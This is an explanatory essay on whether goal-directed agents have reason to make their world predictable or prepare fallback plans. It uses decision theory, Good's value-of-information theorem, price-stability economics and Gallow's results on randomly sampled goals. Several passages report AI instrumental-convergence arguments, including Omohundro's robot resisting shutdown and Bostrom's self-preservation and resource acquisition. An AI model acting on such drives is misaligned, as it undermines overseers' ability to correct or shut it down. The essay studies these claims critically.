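# Do goal-directed agents have reason to seek predictability and prepare contingency plans?

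## The question and the ideas it uses

An agent pursuing a goal in an uncertain world can try to make that world more predictable, and it can plan what to do if something goes wrong. People often do both. For example, a woman whose front door locks when it shuts might hang her keys on the same hook every evening, so that she can predict where they will be in the morning. She might also leave a spare set with a neighbour, which lets her back in if she shuts her keys inside, though it doesn't make her less likely to forget them.

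She has to remember to use the hook every evening, and she has to pay for the spare and trust the neighbour with it. She could also do neither and ring a locksmith if she is ever locked out. Several fields have asked, mostly separately, which of these a rational agent has reason to do. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, supplies the definitions. In research on automated planning, Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that an agent can create and maintain the regularities it relies on, as well as discover them. One example from their later work, which Sotala (2016) quotes in *Simplifying the environment*, is always putting socks in the same drawer. Philosophers writing about advanced artificial intelligence have asked more generally which means would serve almost any goal, so that one could expect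 an agent to use them without knowing what its goal is.

### Expected utility

The standard theory ranks acts by expected utility, which is the average of the values an agent assigns to the possible outcomes of an act, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the woman values an evening on which she walks straight in at 100, and an evening on which she waits for a locksmith at 20. Suppose also that without the hook she leaves her keys inside on one day in twenty. Her expected utility for a day is then

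0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96.

The hook makes a lockout less likely. She forgets only one day in a hundred, so the sum is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2. With the spare and no hook, she forgets as often as before, but a lockout is less bad because it only means a short walk next door, which she values at 80. The sum is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 99. Both figures are higher than 96, but neither subtracts the burden of the precaution itself. If the burden of remembering to use the hook is more than 3.2 on the same scale, she does better without it.

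The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the general formula. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes a set of possible worlds, meaning the ways things could turn out as far as the agent knows, and writes the expected utility of an act *A* as

EU(*A*) = Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*), summed over all worlds *W*.

Here *D*(*W*) is how well world *W* satisfies the agent's desires, and *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is how probable *W* is on the supposition that the agent does *A*. Evidential decision theorists read *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) as the probability of *W* given the news that the agent does *A*, while causal decision theorists read it as the probability that *W* would result from doing *A*. The two readings agree for keys and hooks.

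Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a common argument for assuming that agents maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. According to this argument, an agent that removes every such weakness from itself will act as if it maximised expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that such arguments show what any highly optimised agent must be like, but he adopts the assumption because it is standard and because it leaves goals open, since an expected-utility maximiser can rank outcomes in any order. Results that rest on the assumption apply to real agents only to the extent that those agents come close to maximising expected utility.

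### Means, ends and plans

The woman wants to be indoors, but she may not like hooks. Being indoors has final value for her, or something close to it, whereas the hook has instrumental value because she cares about it for the sake of something else. An instrumental incentive is a reason of this second kind, and an agent can have one without wanting the thing for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that nearly all airline passengers have bought a ticket, but that it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets.

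Predictability can also have final value, since some people like routine for its own sake. Gallow observes that an agent might equally prefer not to know what the future brings. Either preference settles the question for an agent that has it. The question is harder for agents for whom predictability is only a means to other goals.

A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might observe. Tarsney works with decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses or a chance event intervenes. He defines a strategy as a choice of action, or of probabilities for the possible actions, at every point in the tree where the agent has to choose. An ideal agent that selects a whole strategy at the outset has therefore already decided what to do in every emergency in the tree, so the question of whether contingency plans are worth making does not arise in such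 a model.

People do not have such a strategy for their lives, and a narrower term is more useful for them. A contingency plan pairs each of several possible situations with an action, for example "if the keys are in my pocket, unlock the door; if they are not, go next door". The second half is the fallback plan, which applies if the main plan fails. The alternative is replanning, which here means waiting until you are on the doorstep to work out what to do.

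Whether planning ahead is worthwhile depends on planning cost, the time, computation or other resources that an agent uses to work out what to do. Longer menus of options take longer to consider, and Gallow remarks that it can be perfectly rational to want a shorter one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly says that an agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if they take enough resources to acquire, store or run. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less use for it.

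### Predictability of what?

Something is predictable to someone who puts most of their probability on a narrow range of possibilities. The word is ambiguous because it can apply to the environment, to the outcome of an act, or to an agent's own behaviour as others see it.

The woman's environment is predictable when she can tell how things around her will go, such as where the keys will be or when the bus will come. The outcome of an act is predictable when she can tell what will follow if she does it. It is easy to have either without the other. The spare set of keys makes it almost certain that she will be indoors by seven, even though the household is as disorderly as before. Someone who lives in a very orderly town can still bet her savings on a coin toss, whose outcome she can't predict.

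Whether other people can predict her behaviour is a separate question. If she leaves at eight every morning, a neighbour can use that routine to catch her on the way out, and a burglar can use it to choose a time when she is away. Results can also be predictable even when behaviour is not. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a game of chess between a person and a program with enormous computing power. The person cannot predict the program's next move, because that would take equal skill, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win.

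Bostrom mostly discusses predictability in this last sense. He asks how people might predict what a superintelligent machine (one far better than any human at reasoning from ends to means) would do. They might know what goal its designers successfully gave it. If the machine began as a copy of a human mind, they might expect it to inherit that person's motives. Or they might work out which means would be useful for almost any goal. These are ways for observers to predict the machine, and they don't give the machine itself a reason to want a predictable world.

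### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's idea of predicting agents' behavior from widely useful means goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his talk on the paper, he illustrated one of these drives, self-protection, with a chess-playing robot. He argued that the robot's goal gives it reason to resist being switched off, even though the goal concerns only chess, because it can't play chess once it is off.

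Bostrom kept the idea and objected to the word. Few people have a drive to file their tax returns, he noted, although filing them helps with nearly everything else a person might want. His instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A convergent instrumental goal, accordingly, is something useful as a means to a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom discusses five:

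- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged
- cognitive enhancement
- technological perfection
- resource acquisition

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the same five. Predictability is not among them, and neither is the preparation of contingency plans.

Some passages of the 2012 paper nevertheless come close to these ideas. In discussing cognitive enhancement, Bostrom says that agents will tend to value many kinds of information. Information makes the results of acts easier to foresee, but gathering it is different from making the world more predictable, for example by always keeping keys in one place. Under resource acquisition, he mentions backup systems and perimeter defences as possible uses for an agent's surplus resources. A footnote gives a closer example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them,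 it keeps testing whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specification. Each test adds a little less confidence than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other act has higher expected utility. It is using resources for which it has no better use to become more certain of the outcome and to have a chance to correct it. Sotala has since proposed simplifying the environment as another convergent goal.

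The Arbital entry suggests making "a very wide range" precise by drawing up a large set of utility functions that a computer could evaluate in reasonable time, and counting a class of strategies as convergent if the best policy for at least 90% of them falls within it. The entry presents the 90% threshold as arbitrary. Tarsney distinguishes degrees of convergence instead of setting a threshold. He imagines an agent with randomly drawn final goals choosing between two options, one of which ranks higher in some respect, such as power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher option as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Someone who claims that predictability is convergent might mean any of these, and on the weakest reading the claim would be true even if agents were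 exactly as likely to choose the less predictable option.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it, and Gallow thinks this inference is a bad one. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and the attempt might fail. Something has convergent instrumental value if most agents would be better placed with it, and there is convergent pursuit of it if most agents would be rational to go after it. The first doesn't establish the second, which also depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks, and what else it could do instead.

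The alternatives are easy to overlook. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket, but has no reason to buy it if someone else is selling one for $400. Similarly, suppose the woman can fit a keypad lock that fails on one evening in a thousand and lowers her utility by 0.5 a day. Her expected utility is then 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 20 − 0.5 = 99.42, which is more than the hook would give her even if remembering it took no effort. The hook would still be better than doing nothing, but she has no reason to use it. An observer who knows about the hook can conclude only that she will not settle for anything worse than the hook. The breadth of a claim therefore matters a good deal. "Agents will make their surroundings more predictable" covers so many possible acts that a better alternative outside the class may be hard to find, whereas "agents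 will keep things in fixed places" describes an act with many alternatives.

Some people have replied to Gallow that obtaining resources, technology and the rest would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for humans, so the agent would be readier to pursue them. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming small drawbacks assumes something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. He describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. However clever it is, any time it spends improving itself or hoarding resources only delays the milk. Gallow's answer seems right that how much a given delay matters depends on the goal. It is less convincing about how long a task takes or how much computation it uses, because those depend partly on the agent's abilities, and a more capable agent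 might need less time and computation whatever it wanted. Smaller drawbacks would not be enough in any case, because the alternatives may have smaller drawbacks too.

Gallow's theorem about acts that leave less to chance is therefore a result about which acts agents would choose. An argument that agents will seek predictability or prepare fallback plans must also show which acts agents would choose, and whether it can do so depends on three assumptions.

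The first idea is planning cost, the time and effort that thinking takes. If thinking took neither, the woman would lose nothing by waiting until she was on the doorstep to work out what to do. The hook would still keep her from getting locked out so often, but it wouldn't also save her thought. When thinking is slow or takes effort, tidy surroundings and ready-made answers are both more valuable.

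The actions open to her also matter, and they change over time. Even if thinking took no time or effort, she couldn't produce a spare set of keys once she was locked out, because someone has to cut the keys and hand them over beforehand. So a fallback plan that requires physical preparation can't wait until it is needed, though one that consists only of a decision can. If she can always climb in through a kitchen window, neither the hook nor the spare set is worth much.

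The remaining assumption is about what she knows and when she learns it. The value of information is the expected utility gained by learning something before choosing. Without the hook or the spare, her expected utility was 96. If she looks in her bag before she shuts the door, and can go back for the keys without losing any utility, it rises to 100, so looking is worth 4. After the door shuts, looking is worth only what she gains by calling the locksmith sooner.

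## Predictability when planning is free

There is a simple argument that every agent with a goal should want a predictable world. An agent can make better choices in a more predictable world, and better choices raise expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser has an instrumental incentive to make its world more predictable.

Suppose thinking takes no time or effort, so predictability has no value as a way to save thought. The remaining argument conflates learning about variation with removing it. An agent can predict more confidently if it learns more about a world that continues to vary, or if the world stops varying. Someone planning a picnic can check the weather forecast or hold the picnic in a hall. Both make the afternoon easier to predict, but only the forecast lets her take advantage of a fine day.

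*Uncertainty, Instability, and the Competitive Firm* (Shalit, Schmitz and Zilberman, 1982) draws the same distinction for a firm whose selling price fluctuates. The firm faces uncertainty if it has to decide how much to make before it knows the price, but not if it learns the price first, even though the price is equally unstable in both cases.

### Learning about variation

If "more predictable" means only that the agent knows more, the argument is close to a theorem. In a 1931 example from the logician Janina Hosiasson, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose a trip in fine weather is worth 50 to him, a trip in the rain −30, and staying at home 0, and the chance of fine weather is one half. If he has to decide now, he goes, because going has an expected utility of 10. If he can learn the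 weather first, he goes only when it is fine, and his expected utility is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25. The information is therefore worth 15 to him.

To put this generally, let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* in state *s*, where a state is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control. Then

E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*)] ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The left side is the expected utility of seeing the state and then choosing. The right side is the expected utility of choosing first. The proof takes two lines:

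1. In every state, the best act for that state does at least as well as any particular act *a*, so max<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*b*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *s*).
2. Averaging over states gives E[max<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] for every *a*, including the act with the highest average.

The same steps work for an observation that reveals only part of the truth, if one replaces *u*(*a*, *s*) with the expected utility of *a* given the observation. The statistician I. J. Good published that version in 1967 in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if one based on less evidence is also correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished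 note, Hosiasson had given closely related arguments about repeated bets, and L. J. Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954.

The two sides are equal if one act is at least as good as every other whatever the agent observes, because information that never changes what an agent does has no value as a means. If the photographer's sister lived in the town, so that even a wet trip was worth 5, he would go in any case and the forecast would be worth nothing to him.

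Good's theorem also requires that the observation be free and that making it not affect the states that matter. For example, a cook who opens the oven to check on a soufflé may make it collapse. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unrestricted conclusion as clearly false and looks for the error in the proof's presuppositions. The agent must also have definite probabilities and update them in the standard way. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem fails, on plausible decision theories, for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%. Their result raises the question of whether such an agent could rationally pay to avoid information.

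Free and harmless information never lowers the expected utility of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Both sides of the inequality use the same states with the same probabilities, so the theorem compares knowing more with knowing less about one world. By itself, it doesn't give the agent a reason to want a more predictable world.

### Learning sooner

An agent may also want to learn something sooner. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples has 100 to spend over two years, and has an even chance of a promotion that would bring her another 100 in the second year. Her utility is the sum of the logarithms of what she spends in each year. If she learns the outcome at the start, she spends 100 a year with the promotion or 50 a year without it. If she learns it only after the first year, her best plan is to spend about 61 in that year, which leaves her either 139 or 39 for the second. Learning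 early is worth as much to her as spending 5 or 6 per cent more in both years, although it does not change her chance of promotion.

Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, studied this problem for choices between lotteries. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarises the earlier work as showing that a lottery isn't worth its plain expected utility to someone who has to decide how much to consume before it resolves. The preference for early resolution is instrumental in such cases. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, explain it with a similar promotion, then change the example so that the woman has no savings and can't borrow, and so spends the same amount in the first year whatever she learns.

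She might still want to know. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for preferences of this kind, which no single utility function over payoffs can represent. Kreps and Porteus (1979) offered an instrumental interpretation of these preferences, which Ergin and Sarver extend to a broader class. They prove that the agent chooses as if it took some hidden action between the early date and the late one. The woman might be choosing furniture that will suit her future income, or preparing herself mentally for bad news. In another of their examples, a student wants to know which schools will accept her before she ranks them, because ranking schools takes effort. She would not have this reason to want to know early if thinking took no effort.

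It is unclear how common the purely psychological preference is. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite an argument by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that one standard model in finance implies an implausibly strong form of it. Under that model, people would give up about 30% of everything they will ever consume to have all risk resolved early, even though they could do nothing with the news. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) designed an experiment to isolate the preference. Their lotteries assigned work on a tedious task and time watching YouTube instead of money, so that learning the result early wouldn't help subjects plan. In their 2022 paper, as Kubler and colleagues report it, roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent to the timing. An agent with the preference has a reason to want early news, but that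 reason doesn't follow from having a goal. Early news also doesn't remove any variation, since the lottery has the same prizes and probabilities whenever it resolves.

### Removing the variation

Suppose now that the woman drives to work by one of two roads. Each day one of them, at random, is clear and gives her a utility of 100, while the other is congested and gives her 60. If she can see from her window which road is clear, she takes it and gets 100 every day. The council then proposes to adjust the traffic lights so that the cars divide evenly and both roads give her 80 every day. This would make her surroundings perfectly predictable, but she has an instrumental incentive to oppose the plan because she would get 80 instead of 100.

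If she can't see the roads, she might rely on a radio report that names the clear road correctly with probability *q*, which is at least one half. Following the report gives her

100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*.

Listening to the report and acting on it may reduce the value she gets by some amount, *k*. The variation is then better for her than the council's plan as long as 60 + 40*q* − *k* is more than 80, or equivalently, as long as *k* is less than 40*q* − 20.

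| Accuracy of the report | Average utility before costs | Highest cost at which variation is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 80 | 0 |
| 60% | 84 | 4 |
| 75% | 90 | 10 |
| 90% | 96 | 16 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 |

With a report that is right 90% of the time, she takes the wrong road one day in ten and still averages 96. Under the council's plan she would never take the wrong road, because both roads would be equally good, but she would average 80. The simple argument assumes that better choices mean higher expected utility. That is true if the options keep their values, but stabilising can change those values.

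If she has no report, she averages 80 with or without the plan. The same is true if there is only one road, even if she has a perfect report, because she can't act on the information. She needs both a second road and some way to tell which road is clear to gain from the variation.

When an environment stops varying, the state it settles into also matters. If the council set the lights so that the northern road was always clear and the southern road always congested, she would get 100 every day without a radio. This plan is better for her than the other one because the roads still differ and she can always take the better one. Similarly, the hook for her keys made her evenings more predictable, but it raised her expected utility by making the good outcome more likely. Her evenings would be even more predictable if she locked herself out every day, but each would be worth only 20.

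To separate the effect of variation from the effect of a better or worse average, one can compare a varying state with a state fixed at its average. In the example, the state is the pair of values for the two roads, which is either (100, 60) or (60, 100), and the average is (80, 80). The utility of taking a given road is linear in the state, which means that its utility at the average state is the average of its utilities. Let *V*(*s*) be the utility of the best act in state *s*, so that *V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*). If every act is linear in the state, *V* is convex, which means that its value at an average of two states is never more than the average of its two values. To see why, take a state *s* that lies a fraction λ of the way from *t* to *r*. For every act *a*,

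*u*(*a*, *s*) = λ*u*(*a*, *r*) + (1 − λ)*u*(*a*, *t*) ≤ λ*V*(*r*) + (1 − λ)*V*(*t*),

and since this holds for every act, it holds for the best one. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, then gives

E[*V*(*s*)] ≥ *V*(E[*s*]).

An agent that sees the state before acting therefore does at least as well when the state varies as when it is fixed at its average. The gain equals the value of the information, because an agent that can't see the state gets *V*(E[*s*]) whether or not it varies. For a driver with a perfect report, the gain is 100 − 80 = 20.

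The comparison assumes that the agent has the same acts available in both worlds. Shalit and colleagues note that firms facing uncertain prices have different costs and production structures from firms in stable markets, and that a comparison that leaves out such long-run changes is incomplete. For example, a driver who could count on steady traffic might take a job with a strict starting time.

### The dispute over unstable prices

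Economists found the convexity argument in the 1940s, when they asked whether governments should stabilise crop prices. Waugh (1944), in *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?*, argued that consumers do better when prices vary around an average than when prices stay fixed at that average. Walter Oi argued in 1961 that competitive firms also do better when prices vary.

A small market shows how both can be true. Firms can make *y* units a day at a total cost of *y*²/2, so their most profitable output equals the price. Buyers want 12 − *p* units at price *p*. Their surplus, what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, is (12 − *p*)²/2. The two cases to compare are a price that is equally likely to be 4 or 8 and a price that is always 6.

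| Price | Firms make | Profit | Buyers want | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Average of those two days | 6 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| 6 every day | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |

Firms gain because they produce more when the price is high, and buyers gain because they buy more when it is low. Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (2026) explains Oi's result with a graph of profit against price. The curve gets steeper as the price rises, so a straight line between the low-price profit and the high-price profit lies above it. In this model, a firm that commits to 6 units before it knows the price earns 6*p* − 18, which is linear in the price and averages 18, the same as with a stable price. The post's suggestion that such a firm might still earn more on average than it would at a stable price therefore doesn't hold in this model.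 Friberg and Martensen's *Variability and average profits* shows that Oi's reasoning also applies to variable input prices and to firms that face a downward-sloping demand curve.

As with the roads, the level at which the price is stabilised matters. Boyd and Bellemare (2019), in *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Price Risk*, report that Waugh returned to the question in 1966 and concluded that a consumer would gain if prices settled at or below their weighted mean. In the small market, weighting each price by the quantity bought at that price gives a mean of about 5.33, which is below the unweighted mean of 6 because buyers purchase more when the good is cheap.

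In his reply, *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability* (1972), Paul Samuelson argued that a government couldn't make everyone richer by disturbing a stable market, even if both sides gain from unstable prices. The small market would settle at a price of 6 if left alone, since firms make 6 units at that price and buyers want 6. On a day when the price is 8, firms make 8 units and buyers take only 4. On a day when it is 4, buyers want 8 units and firms make only 4. To keep such prices going, someone has to buy 4 units for 32 on each expensive day and sell them for 16 on each cheap day, losing an average of 8 a day, while firms and buyers together gain only 4.

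Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), in *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, explain the principle behind Samuelson's reply. Under standard assumptions a competitive equilibrium is efficient, so any move away from it must make someone worse off. This answers the claim that instability could benefit everyone, but it doesn't show that an individual facing prices that already vary would be better off if they were stable. The driver is in that individual's position, because she gains from differences in traffic that she didn't create.

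Newbery and Stiglitz also found exceptions to Samuelson's conclusion in markets that vary because of outside factors, such as the weather, and in which people can't fully insure themselves. Suppose a farming region harvests 80 tonnes in a bad year and 120 in a good one, and buyers always spend 9,600 on the crop. The price is 120 a tonne in bad years and 80 in good ones, so the farmers earn 9,600 every year. A government that stores grain in good years and sells it in bad ones could hold the price at 96. The farmers would then earn 7,680 in bad years and 11,520 in good ones. Stabilising the price would leave their average income unchanged but make their income vary unpredictably from year to year. They might work less as a result, and buyers could lose more from the smaller harvests than they gained from steadier supplies. Newbery and Stiglitz show that, under some conditions, stabilising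 the price makes both farmers and buyers worse off.

The opposite happens if buyers hardly reduce their purchases when the price rises. A poor harvest then raises the price so much that farmers earn more than in a good year, and a stable price can make their income steadier. Whether a farmer should want stable prices depends on how prices move with harvests, which can't be inferred from how much prices vary.

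### Risk aversion

Farmers are risk-averse if each extra unit of income is worth less to them than the one before. Their utility is then a concave function of income, so they prefer a guaranteed income to a gamble with the same average. People often have risk aversion in mind when they say that an agent will want predictability. Risk aversion gives the agent a reason to want the outcomes of its acts to be predictable, which may or may not require a predictable environment.

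Suppose instead that the figures for the two roads are amounts of money that a courier earns, not utilities. Her utility for earning *x* is −1200/*x*, which is −12 for 100, −15 for 80 and −20 for 60. Without any report she averages −16, the utility of earning 75 for certain, so she would rather have both roads stable at 80. With a perfect report she earns 100 every day, so she prefers the varying roads however risk-averse she is. With a report of accuracy *q* her expected utility is −12*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is better than −15 only if *q* is more than 62.5%. A risk-neutral courier would need only a report that was better than guessing, so risk aversion raises the accuracy the courier needs to benefit from variation.

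Later work on prices found a similar balance. *Consumer's Surplus, Price Instability, and Consumer Welfare* (1980), by Turnovsky and colleagues, identifies four things that decide whether a consumer prefers the price of one good to be unstable rather than stable: how strongly demand responds to price, how strongly it responds to income, the good's share of the budget, and the consumer's risk aversion. In Boyd and Bellemare's summary, stronger responses favour instability, risk aversion favours stability, and a larger budget share can favour either. For producers, Schmitz and colleagues found in 1981 that risk aversion favours stability, while output that responds more readily to price favours instability. Both sets of results fit the two-road example, in which variation is good for an agent to the extent that the agent can respond to it.

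Finkelshtain and Chalfant, whose work Boyd and Bellemare also review, studied farming families who eat part of what they grow. The same family can benefit from a stable price for what it sells and from unstable prices for what it eats, because it can switch to whichever food is cheap.

Expected-utility theory does not require an agent to be risk-averse about any particular thing. An agent that values each additional paperclip equally has no reason to accept fewer paperclips on average in return for a more certain number. Arguing that agents in general want predictable outcomes therefore requires a reason to think their utilities are usually concave in whatever varies.

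### When no response helps

Concavity can also come from the physical situation. Suppose a clinic keeps a medicine that must stay at 5°C because both warmth and cold damage it. Its value after a night in the store is 100 − (*t* − 5)², where *t* is the temperature. If the store is equally likely to be at 2°C or 8°C, the average temperature is 5°C, but the medicine is worth 91 every morning, compared with 100 if the store stayed at 5°C. The clinic therefore has reason to pay up to 9 a night to remove the variation. If no one can do anything about the temperature during the night, learning it doesn't help, so the clinic has no reason to pay for even a perfectly accurate thermometer.

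Most situations lie somewhere between the roads and the medicine. The gain from having a varying state that the agent can see, compared with a state fixed at its average, is always equal to

(value of information) − (loss from unseen variation),

where the loss from unseen variation is how much worse the agent would do if the state varied and it had to choose without looking. In symbols, the loss is max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, E[*s*]) − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)], and subtracting it from the value of information, E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)], leaves the gain. For the roads, with a perfect report, the value of information is 20 and the loss is 0, so variation is better by 20. For the medicine the value of information is 0 and the loss is 9. If the information is imperfect or costly, one uses what it is worth after costs.

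The two terms can also cancel out. Suppose someone wants clothes that suit the temperature, and loses the square of the difference if they don't. If the day will be 10°C or 20°C with equal probability and she can't tell which, her best choice is to dress for 15°C, and she loses 25. A perfect forecast would remove the whole loss, and so would a climate in which it is always 15°C. The simple argument comes closest to being right here, because an agent that lacks a good forecast has reason to want steadier weather. But once she has a perfect forecast that takes no effort or resources to get or use, she gains nothing more from steadier weather.

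## Agents with random goals and acts that leave less to chance

The driver, the courier and the clinic had known utilities, so one could calculate whether they would gain from steadier surroundings. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can't calculate this, but may still be able to say which acts the agent is more likely to choose. Gallow treats the unknown goal as a random draw from all possible goals and asks what a rational agent with that goal would do. He finds a bias towards acts whose consequences are more certain.

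### Drawing desires at random

In Gallow's formula for expected utility, the function *D* represents the agent's desires by assigning each world a value. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow explained that a world includes all of history and every region of space. An agent can therefore have desires about worlds in which it dies early or never exists.

To someone who knows nothing about the agent's desires, each *D*(*W*) is a random quantity. Gallow says that desires are "sampled randomly" if they meet three main conditions, along with a technical one that rules out ties:

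- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each value is symmetric about μ, so it is as likely to be above μ by more than a given amount as to be below μ by more than that amount.
- The values are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

For his result about chance, Gallow also assumes that every value has the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and he then calls the desires "sampled normally". He assumes a finite number of worlds, and an independent normal draw for each world meets all his conditions. One reader of the draft suspected that no distribution could meet them if there were unlimited worlds and desires.

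Gallow samples goals this way because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He argues that if an observer can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, the observer's probabilities should not favour some goals over others. Each of his results takes a decision as given, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face.

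### Small worlds and grand worlds

Suppose a vending machine has one button each for tea, coffee and soup, and a fourth that dispenses one of the three at random. If a customer cares only about which drink she gets, the fourth button can't be better for her than all the others, because its expected utility is an average of the three drinks' utilities and can't exceed the largest of them. Gallow's case *Certain and Uncertain Acts* has the same structure. Each world has an act that is sure to bring it about, and one further act might bring about any of the worlds.

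Gallow calls this a small-world decision because the same world can follow from different acts. For example, getting tea counts as the same world whichever button produced it. In a grand-world decision, each world specifies which act the agent chose, so no world can follow from two different acts. Getting tea by pressing "tea" and getting it by luck are then different worlds, and the customer might enjoy the surprise of getting it by luck. Gallow proves that, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act better than all the others.

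He thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike stopping work to gather resources, and a model that omits the interruption would leave out a reason against gathering them.

Whether the random button can be the best choice depends on this distinction. In the small-world version, with values drawn independently from a normal distribution, it has no chance of being best. In the grand-world version, with desires sampled normally over six worlds, it is best about 18.5% of the time, and each of the other buttons is best about 27.2% of the time. An observer could not rule out the random button in the grand-world version, though it is still the least likely choice.

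### Any two acts are evenly matched

Gallow's Proposition 3 is that randomly sampled desires are just as likely to favour one act over another as the other way round. For any two acts *A* and *B*,

Pr(EU(*A*) > EU(*B*)) = Pr(EU(*B*) > EU(*A*)),

where Pr is the observer's probability. This holds in small-world and grand-world decisions alike. Gallow proves it with characteristic functions, but there is a shorter argument. The difference between the two expected utilities is

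EU(*A*) − EU(*B*) = Σ [*P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) − *P*<sub>*B*</sub>(*W*)] × [*D*(*W*) − μ].

Subtracting μ from every world's value doesn't change the difference between the acts, because the probabilities for each act add up to 1. Reflecting any desire function about μ moves a world that was 3 above the average to 3 below it. Because the values are symmetric and independent, the reflected function is exactly as probable as the original. Reflection also reverses the sign of the difference, so every desire function that favours *A* has an equally probable counterpart that favours *B*.

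Suppose an agent with random desires must choose between two acts, one that leads to a single world for certain and one that could lead to any of a million. The agent is equally likely to choose either. In Tarsney's terms, predictability and unpredictability are both weakly convergent in this choice, and neither is strictly convergent.

### Three or more acts

Evenly matched pairs do not imply that each act is equally likely to be the best of three. To see why, consider how much an act's expected utility varies from one possible set of desires to another. Expected utility weights the value of each world by its probability, so if the values are independent and each has variance σ², then

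Var(EU(*A*)) = σ² × Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)² = σ²‖*P*<sub>*A*</sub>‖².

The standard deviation of the act's expected utility is therefore σ‖*P*<sub>*A*</sub>‖, where ‖*P*<sub>*A*</sub>‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Gallow says that an act leaves less to chance when ‖*P*<sub>*A*</sub>‖ is larger. This value is 1 for an act certain to lead to one particular world, and 1/√*n* for an act that could lead to any of *n* equally likely worlds.

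Every act has the same average expected utility, μ, across the agent's possible goals, but the expected utility of a more predictable act is more often far from μ. An act that might lead to many worlds could lead to some the agent likes and some it dislikes, and these tend to cancel out in the act's expected utility. Similarly, a small town is more likely than a big city to have the highest rate of a rare disease in a given year, and also more likely to have the lowest.

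Proposition 4 is that, if desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the probability that an act is best in a grand-world decision increases with ‖*P*<sub>*A*</sub>‖. Suppose an agent has three acts. Act 1 leads to one world for certain, act 2 to either of two equally likely worlds, and act 3 to any of ten equally likely worlds. With σ set to 1, the acts' expected utilities have variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

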